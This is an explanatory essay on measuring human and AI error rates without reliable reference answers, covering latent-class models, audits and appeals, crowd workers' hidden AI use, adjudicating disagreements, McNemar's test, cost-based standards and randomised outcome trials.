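Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla answer the same 100 yes/no questions. All three agree on 51. Ana disagrees with the other two on 11, Ben on 15 and Carla on 23. For simplicity, assume that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often and that each person is equally accurate on both.

If the majority is always right, Ana's accuracy is 89%, Ben's is 85% and Carla's is 77%. Now take a question where Ana disagrees with the others. Either Ana is wrong and the others are right, or the reverse:

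Ana wrong, Ben and Carla right: 0.11 × 0.85 × 0.77 = 0.072

Ana right, Ben and Carla wrong: 0.89 × 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.031

The probability that the majority is right is therefore 0.072 ÷ (0.072 + 0.031), or 70%. Ana gets credit for 0.3 of a correct answer, and Ben and Carla get 0.7 each. Doing this for all 100 questions gives new estimates, and the calculation starts again with those.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
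|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| After one round | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After two rounds | 87.9% | 81.7% | 71.0% |
| Final estimate | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The majority vote made Ben and Carla look too good because their own mistakes had decided some of the votes.

With three people, the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to determine the three unknown accuracies. Two people have only one agreement rate for two unknowns, much as a single test score can't determine both a system's accuracy and its reference's. Even with three people, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70% with every correct answer reversed, so the evaluator has to assume that people generally do better than guessing.

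If people can have different error rates for "yes" and "no" items, and the share of "yes" items is unknown, three people are still just enough to estimate their error rates. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two diagnostic tests can be enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of the disease. Similarly, two coders could be enough if both code records from a hospital where 5% of patients have diabetes and from another where 40% do. Each coder's error rates have to be the same at both hospitals, which is doubtful if one hospital keeps messier records.

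Both methods also assume that, among questions with the same correct answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions are misleading and Ana, Ben and Carla all answer them wrongly, but are as accurate as before on the other 80. Their true accuracies fall to 72%, 64% and 56%, but because they now agree more often, the estimates rise to 91%, 85% and 78%. With only three raters, the model can fit these answers perfectly, so the evaluator can't tell from the results that the estimates are wrong.

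Recent studies apply these models to AI systems by treating each system as a rater. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this approach when agreement between the AI systems is poor (kappa below 0.4). It compares the Dawid-Skene model with GLAD, which also estimates how difficult each item is. GLAD can represent items on which people are close to guessing, but not items that lead most people to the same wrong answer.

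*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid-Skene method with only two raters, both AI models. The researchers started the calculation from 400 human labels and assumed that each model was usually right. Two raters don't provide enough information for a unique solution, so the estimated accuracies depend partly on the starting labels and that assumption.

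*VGGSounder* (2025) kept trusted labels fixed throughout the calculation, which ties the estimates more firmly to known answers. But it had no track record for its in-house experts, so it assumed from the start that they were highly accurate. That assumption may be reasonable for producing good labels, but an evaluator can't use the results to measure how often those experts err.

Adding AI raters is risky because they may share mistakes. Suppose a person is right on 95% of yes/no items, and two AI models are each right on 90% but always give the same answer. If the person's errors are unrelated to theirs, the method estimates that both models are 100% accurate and the person is 86% accurate, which ranks the person below the models when the person is actually more accurate. The *Guidelines* warn that high agreement between models can reflect shared bias and recommend checking a sample against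 human experts.

### Audits, appeals and corrections

Records of human error are the cheapest source because many organisations already have them. An audit provides a human error rate for an organisation's ordinary work only if the audited cases are a random sample of that work.

Appeals leave out most decisions. Suppose an insurer makes 10,000 decisions, customers appeal 200 and the insurer overturns 80. The 40% overturn rate applies only to decisions that someone thought worth appealing. Dividing the 80 reversals by all 10,000 decisions gives 0.8%, which is the minimum error rate if the reversals were all correct. Appeals also miss claims that the insurer wrongly accepted, since those customers won't appeal.

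A small random check of the other decisions can fill the gap, just as an elusion test estimates what a document review missed. If reviewers check 300 of the 9,800 decisions that nobody appealed and find nine errors, the estimated error rate for that group is 3%, or about 294 errors. Adding the 80 reversals gives an overall error rate of about 3.7%, more than four times the minimum.

Published corrections, like appeals, include only the errors that someone noticed and reported, so a widely read article may have more corrections than an obscure one with more mistakes. A rise in corrections can mean that the work got worse or that readers got more attentive.

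Double-keying is less selective because it covers every record. But organisations normally review only the mismatches, so the matching records need a random check too. If the organisation has kept each person's original entries, an evaluator can also use the methods for estimating accuracy without an answer key, though most need more than two people.

Old records have another advantage, which is that people made them before they could ask a chatbot for help.

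### Finding people who work without AI

A new baseline measures human error only if people do the work themselves. In 2023, researchers asked 161 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, to summarise scientific abstracts. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* estimates that about a third of the workers used a language model. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for AI, so workers probably used language models more for this task than for most others at the time.

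A later study, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, used a more direct method, recording the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. Some may have had help from another person instead of AI, and the method would miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer.

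Even a minority of participants secretly using AI can change whether a system appears to outperform people. Suppose people err on 10% of items without AI and 2% with it. If 9% of them secretly use AI, the measured human error rate is 9.3%, and if a third do, it is 7.3%. A system that errs on 8% would appear better than people in the first case but worse in the second. If participants use the system under test, the evaluator is partly comparing the system with itself.

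Secret AI use also undermines the cheaper methods. Two checkers who consult the same chatbot will tend to miss the same errors, so the estimated total number of errors will be too low. In the 2023 study, summaries that appeared to come from a language model were more similar to each other than human-written summaries were. Similar answers would raise agreement between raters and make every rater look more accurate in a Dawid-Skene model.

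Many researchers have come across the problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a language model. This is a share of researchers, not of workers, and some may have overlooked AI use or suspected it wrongly. (Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

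Fully automated participants seem to be rarer than people who use AI for help. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, in which fewer than 1% contained text that a person probably hadn't written. The figure on Amazon Mechanical Turk was 16% of 400 responses. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, which it hasn't let outside researchers test. The study looked for chatbots that complete surveys, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that people use AI for help.

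Paid AI trainers, including some hired as experts, also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI on OpenAI projects. Two of his sources worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers and prohibits the practice. One contractor described seeing it "all the time", but Cox gives no measured rate. Tangermann (2026), in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*, reports that Mercor also caught people using AI to rate AI outputs, although contractors have to install time-tracking software.

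Preventing AI use is difficult. In a second experiment with 720 Prolific workers, asking them directly not to use AI and showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 workers with strong signs of AI use, only 11 admitted it. Blocking copy and paste removes one of the best clues for detecting AI use. Asking workers not to use AI may also have changed how they worked, since those who were asked kept fewer of the original keywords, even in summaries that seemed to be their own. According to Cox, an internal document told people who review OpenAI contractors' work not to use AI detection tools because the tools are unreliable.

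Supervised testing would prevent most secret use of AI, but some professionals no longer want to work without it. In an experiment with 57 software developers, METR (2026) randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. In surveys, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

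METR was measuring speed, but the same selection would affect an error rate. If people hold back the tasks they find hardest without AI, those who remain will look more accurate than developers in general would be on the full range of work. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also stop participants from choosing which to leave out, though they could still refuse to take part.

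*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot that METR published in November 2026, randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Because all the participants had AI, METR didn't have to find people willing to work unaided, and it could still measure how much more the newer model helped. But the pilot can't show how well people would have done without AI, and an error rate measured this way would apply only to people using a particular model.

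## Claims that can be tested without a human error rate

An evaluator can show that a system makes fewer mistakes than a person without knowing how many mistakes either makes. The evaluator also doesn't need a human error rate to show that a system is accurate enough for a particular job, or that the job turns out better when people use the system.

### Judging only the disagreements

Suppose a person and a system answer the same 1,000 items, and nobody has reliable reference answers. They agree on 880 items and differ on 120. A judge then works out the correct answers to the 120:

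| Judge's finding | Items |
|---|---|
| System right, person wrong | 70 |
| Person right, system wrong | 40 |
| Both wrong | 10 |

On each of the other 880 items, the two are either both right or both wrong, so these items don't affect the difference in accuracy. The system therefore got 30 more items right and is 3 percentage points more accurate on this set. The judge had to examine only 120 items to establish this.

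Both error rates are still unknown. The system made 50 mistakes on the disputed items and the person made 80, so their error rates across all 1,000 items are at least 5% and 8%. Any mistakes they share on the other 880 items would raise both rates equally.

| Shared mistakes | System's error rate | Person's error rate | Reduction in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 8% | 38% |
| 50 | 10% | 13% | 23% |
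| 200 | 25% | 28% | 11% |

The evaluator can report the gap of 3 points, but can't say that the system "cuts errors by more than a third".

Medical laboratories use a similar procedure to compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) says that checking only the disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not how much more often. The guidance is mainly concerned with other measures, such as the share of sick patients that each test detects, which is why its statement seems to contradict the 3-point result.

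In the FDA's example, two tests differ on 9 of 220 patients, and a reliable method agrees with the new test on 8 of them. The new test is therefore correct for seven more patients than the old one, or 3.2% of the total. It also detects four more sick patients. That raises the share of sick patients detected by 7.8 percentage points if 51 patients are sick, but by only 4 points if 100 are, and the disagreements don't show how many are sick. The gap could also change in a group with a different share of sick patients.

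The guidance warns against correcting the old test's results on the disputed patients and then treating all its results as the truth. In the example, the new test makes eight mistakes, so its true accuracy is 96.4%. It would appear to be 99.5% accurate because the old test makes seven of the same mistakes, and those would never be corrected. Even settling the disputes by tossing a coin would make the new test look better, since this could only turn disputes into agreements.

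### Testing whether the lead is luck

McNemar's test checks whether a lead like 70 to 40 could easily be chance. If the person and the system were equally accurate, each item that only one of them got right would be equally likely to go either way. With b items won by the system and c won by the person, the test calculates:

(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here the formula gives 29² ÷ 110, or 7.6. Equally accurate competitors would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, and a value of 7.6 or more about 0.6% of the time. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, the formula leaves out items that both got right or both got wrong. Those items do affect the gap in percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 2 points, so the system's lead is probably between 1 and 5 points.

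The same proportions would prove little in a small test. If the system won 7 of 100 items and the person won 4, the gap would still be 3 points, but equally accurate competitors would produce a gap at least that large about 55% of the time. For small numbers, evaluators can calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which one method wins eight of 20 items and the other wins one. Equally accurate methods would produce a result at least that lopsided 3.9% of the time, so even a small test can provide some evidence if the difference is large.

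A significant result applies only to the person who supplied the answers, and another person might have beaten the system.

### Hiding the source of each answer

The judge will make mistakes too. As with GDPval's graders, mistakes unrelated to who gave the answer usually shrink the gap. Favouritism is more dangerous because it can create a gap where there is none. If the true result is a tie at 55 each, a judge who wrongly sides with the system on 15 items turns it into 70 to 40.

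*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar pattern in simulations comparing two diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference. The difference in accuracy was strongly biased only if one test's errors closely tracked the reference's and the other's didn't. The odds ratio was more biased, even when the errors were unrelated. An expert who wrote the system's instructions is therefore a poor judge, as is another AI model trained on the same data, because either may share the system's errors.

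In blinded adjudication, judges don't know which answer came from the system. The evaluator puts the answers in the same format, and shows them in random order. Explanations should also be removed, since the AI's reasoning may have persuaded the document review expert who changed some of his decisions after reading it. Judges may still recognise a system's style, so it helps to ask them to guess the source of each answer. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

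*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of copying data from medical studies for systematic reviews. In one, people did all the work. In the other, a Claude model extracted the data and a person checked it. Blinded adjudicators compared the two methods on 9,341 pieces of data from 63 studies.

The adjudicators found errors in 11.0% of the human-only data and 9.0% of the AI-assisted data. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.7% and 2.5%. The result applies to people checking models from 2023 and 2024 and doesn't show how accurate those models were on their own.

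The two methods gave different results for 22.8% of the data, but their error rates add up to only 20%, so the adjudicators seem to have accepted both versions of some items. A judge therefore needs the option of calling both answers acceptable, because a forced choice would count a harmless difference as an error.

### Sampling the agreed items

An evaluator can estimate the number of shared mistakes by having the judge check a random sample of the items on which the system and the person agreed. Suppose the judge checks 200 of the 880 and finds six wrong answers, or 3%. The full 880 would then contain about 26 shared mistakes. Adding these to the mistakes on the disputed items gives error rates of about 7.6% for the system and 10.6% for the person.

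These estimates are uncertain because they depend on six mistakes. The 95% interval runs from about 12 to 56 shared mistakes, which puts the system's error rate between 6.2% and 10.6% and the person's between 9.2% and 13.6%. For any given number of shared mistakes, the person's error rate is 3 points higher than the system's.

The calculation has to weight each sampled item correctly. The judge has now examined 320 items, and the system was wrong on 56 of them. Dividing 56 by 320 gives an error rate of 17.5%, which is much too high because the judge examined every disputed item but fewer than a quarter of the agreed ones.

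The judge should answer the sampled items before seeing the shared answer, because it's easy to accept an answer that two others have already given. Mixing these items with the disputed ones also helps, because the judge then can't tell which are which.

### Break-even figures

When there are no human answers to compare with, an evaluator who knows the system's error rate can still state how often people would have to err for the system to be better.

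Suppose a company tests software that reads the amounts on scanned invoices. It runs the software on 2,000 invoices whose correct amounts it knows from settled payments, and the software misreads 40 of them, or 2%. The software is therefore more accurate than clerks only if clerks misread more than 2%. Because the test covers only 2,000 invoices, the software's true error rate could be as high as 2.7%, so a cautious company would compare the clerks' error rate with 2.7% instead.

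The figure changes if some mistakes cost more than others. If a software mistake costs twice as much to fix as a clerk's, because it affects a whole batch of invoices, clerks would have to misread more than 4% before the software reduced the cost of mistakes.

Evidence that only sets a minimum for the human error rate can then settle the comparison. If two clerks read the same invoices independently and disagree on 8% of the amounts, their average error rate is at least 4%, by the halving rule. That is above the cautious 2.7%, so the software is more accurate than these clerks on average, if the disagreement rate comes from a large enough sample. If they disagree on 2%, their average error rate is at least 1%, which doesn't settle the comparison.

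### Ranges of plausible human rates

A range is useful when an evaluator can rule out very low and very high human error rates. Suppose the clerks' disagreements show that they misread at least 1% of amounts, and the company's accounts would have shown large discrepancies if the clerks had misread more than 4%. The company then makes a comparative claim only if it holds at every rate from 1% to 4%. The table applies this rule to three systems, each tested on 2,000 invoices.

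| System's error rate | 95% interval | What the company may say |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% to 0.9% | More accurate than the clerks |
| 2% | 1.5% to 2.7% | No comparison possible |
| 6% | 5.0% to 7.1% | Less accurate than the clerks |

A vendor could call the 2% system better than clerks by setting the lower limit of the human range at 3%, so the evaluator should choose the limits before seeing the system's results and explain where they came from. If estimates vary as widely as they do for medical coders, the range may be too wide to support any comparison.

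*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* tested software that looks for strokes on head scans. The researchers had only the human readers' final consensus as a reference, so they couldn't measure how often the readers had disagreed. To allow for mistakes in the consensus, they recalculated the software's accuracy assuming that the consensus had detected 95%, 97% or 99% of strokes.

A second analysis used detection rates for the consensus drawn at random from a distribution with an average of 92%. None of the three rates in the first analysis was 92%, so a conclusion that held for all three might not hold at that rate.

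### A standard based on the use

A buyer can also ignore human performance and decide what the work requires, as MBABench-2.0 did for financial spreadsheets. The buyer has to decide which mistakes matter, what each one costs and how much cost is tolerable.

Suppose the company processes 10,000 invoices a month. A wrong amount costs $40 to correct and a misspelled supplier name costs $2. The company is willing to spend up to $4,000 a month on corrections.

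| Per month | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amounts | 50 | 120 |
| Misspelled names | 300 | 50 |
| Total mistakes | 350 | 170 |
| Cost of corrections | $2,600 | $4,900 |

System A meets the standard and System B doesn't, although B makes half as many mistakes. A single accuracy figure would have favoured B.

Canada's rules for captions on live television also weight mistakes by their effect. In the scoring method that the regulator CRTC (2019) adopted, a paraphrase that keeps the full meaning costs nothing. A misspelling that viewers can easily decode costs a quarter of a point, losing the main idea costs half a point, and a believable but false statement costs a full point. The score is:

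(captioned words − points deducted) ÷ captioned words × 100

Broadcasters need a score of at least 98. A ten-minute sample of 1,500 words can therefore lose 30 points, which allows 120 easily decoded misspellings or 30 false statements. The weights are also crude because they treat all subjects as equally important, so a wrong evacuation route loses as many points as a wrong football score.

The people harmed by mistakes should help set the standard. A vendor choosing alone would be tempted to pick one its product already meets. In Canada, the proposed captioning standard came from a working group that included associations for deaf and hard of hearing people as well as broadcasters and captioning companies. One captioning company wanted a score of 99, but the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, kept 98, the level used internationally. Small stations, some of which used speech recognition software,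 asked for a temporary limit of 97. The CRTC refused, partly because it didn't want those stations' viewers to get worse captions.

A common objection is that people may not meet the standard either. This happened in Canada, where an earlier rule required 95% of words in live captions to match the speech exactly. In 2014 the broadcasters reported that none of them were meeting it. They argued that the rate was often impossible to reach. The CRTC suspended the rule in 2016 and later replaced it with the weighted score.

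This failure was partly a reason to change the measure, because the old rule penalised paraphrases that didn't harm viewers. But a score of 98 under the new method can't be compared with 95% under the old one, so the change doesn't show that captions improved. Human performance also influenced the standard. CRTC (2015) says an accuracy rate is meant to set a "realistic and achievable" level of quality.

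A regulator that can punish broadcasters for missing a standard has good reason to ask whether anyone can meet it. A company choosing software doesn't need its standard to be achievable, since it can decide that the work isn't safe to automate. But if its clerks also miss the standard, rejecting the software could leave the company with a worse process. Checking only the cases where the clerks and the software disagree can show which is more accurate, even if both fall short.

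A standard based on use also needs consistent judges. After three hours of training, the Canadian evaluators' scores were inconsistent. More extensive training and certification made the scores more consistent, and the CRTC now requires certified evaluators.

### Measuring the outcome

Some work, such as interviewing job applicants, has no reference answers because nobody can say what a correct result would be. There is no single correct way to conduct an interview, and employers rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed. Researchers can still measure what happens afterwards.

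In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a randomised trial with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the direct comparison between AI and human interviewers covered 53,660 applications. The AI and human interviewers followed the same interview guide, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

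Of the applicants assigned to a human interviewer, 8.70% received a job offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

Most of the increase in job starts and retention follows from the extra offers. With 12% more offers, 12% more applicants would start even if each offer were no more likely to lead to a start. But among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be employed after a month. The extra offers therefore don't seem to have gone to less suitable people.

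Recruiters in the trial knew whether an interview was the AI's or their own, and they gave the AI's applicants higher interview scores. The AI may have drawn out more useful information, as the transcripts suggest, or recruiters may have been more lenient about interviews they hadn't conducted. The trial can't show how often either kind of interview led a recruiter to reject a good applicant, because rejected applicants never started work.

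Staying for a month is a weak sign of a good hire, although Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report in a revised version that hired workers' productivity didn't decline. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study, said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

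Outcomes can also be too rare to reveal a modest improvement. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave about half of 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics an assistant based on GPT-4o. Experts gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans in the assisted clinicians' notes. But treatment failed for 2.2% of these clinicians' patients, compared with 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients.

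After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the assistant's effect was between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. The trial can't show whether the better notes helped patients. Detecting a modest effect on hospitalisations and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

### Wording the claim

The FDA recommends reporting "agreement" instead of accuracy when a test has been compared only with an unverified method. The same rule suits AI systems scored only against unchecked human answers.

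Two studies of laboratory tests for infections show how to report disagreements between tests. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated the disputed samples but left the original performance figures unchanged. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* first reported agreement "without inferring clinical truth". For four viruses, it then retested disputed samples with a third test and used the majority result as the reference. The new test's own result counted toward that majority, so it helped determine the reference used to evaluate it, which the FDA advises against.

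These model sentences match the claim to the evidence:

| Evidence | What the evaluator may write |
|---|---|
| A blinded judge settled the disagreements | "On these 1,000 items, the system was right 3 percentage points more often than the person we tested. We don't know how often either was wrong." |
| Only the system's error rate is known | "The system misread 2% of amounts. It is more accurate than clerks only if they misread more than 2%, and nobody has measured how often they do." |
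| The system met a standard based on its use | "The system's mistakes cost less than our limit of $4,000 a month. We don't know whether our clerks meet that limit." |
| A randomised trial measured outcomes | "Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. The trial didn't measure how often either kind of interview led to the wrong decision." |
| The system matched unchecked human answers | "The system gave the same code as the hospital's coders for 90% of records. Nobody has measured how accurate those coders are, so we can't say whether the system is better or worse than people." |
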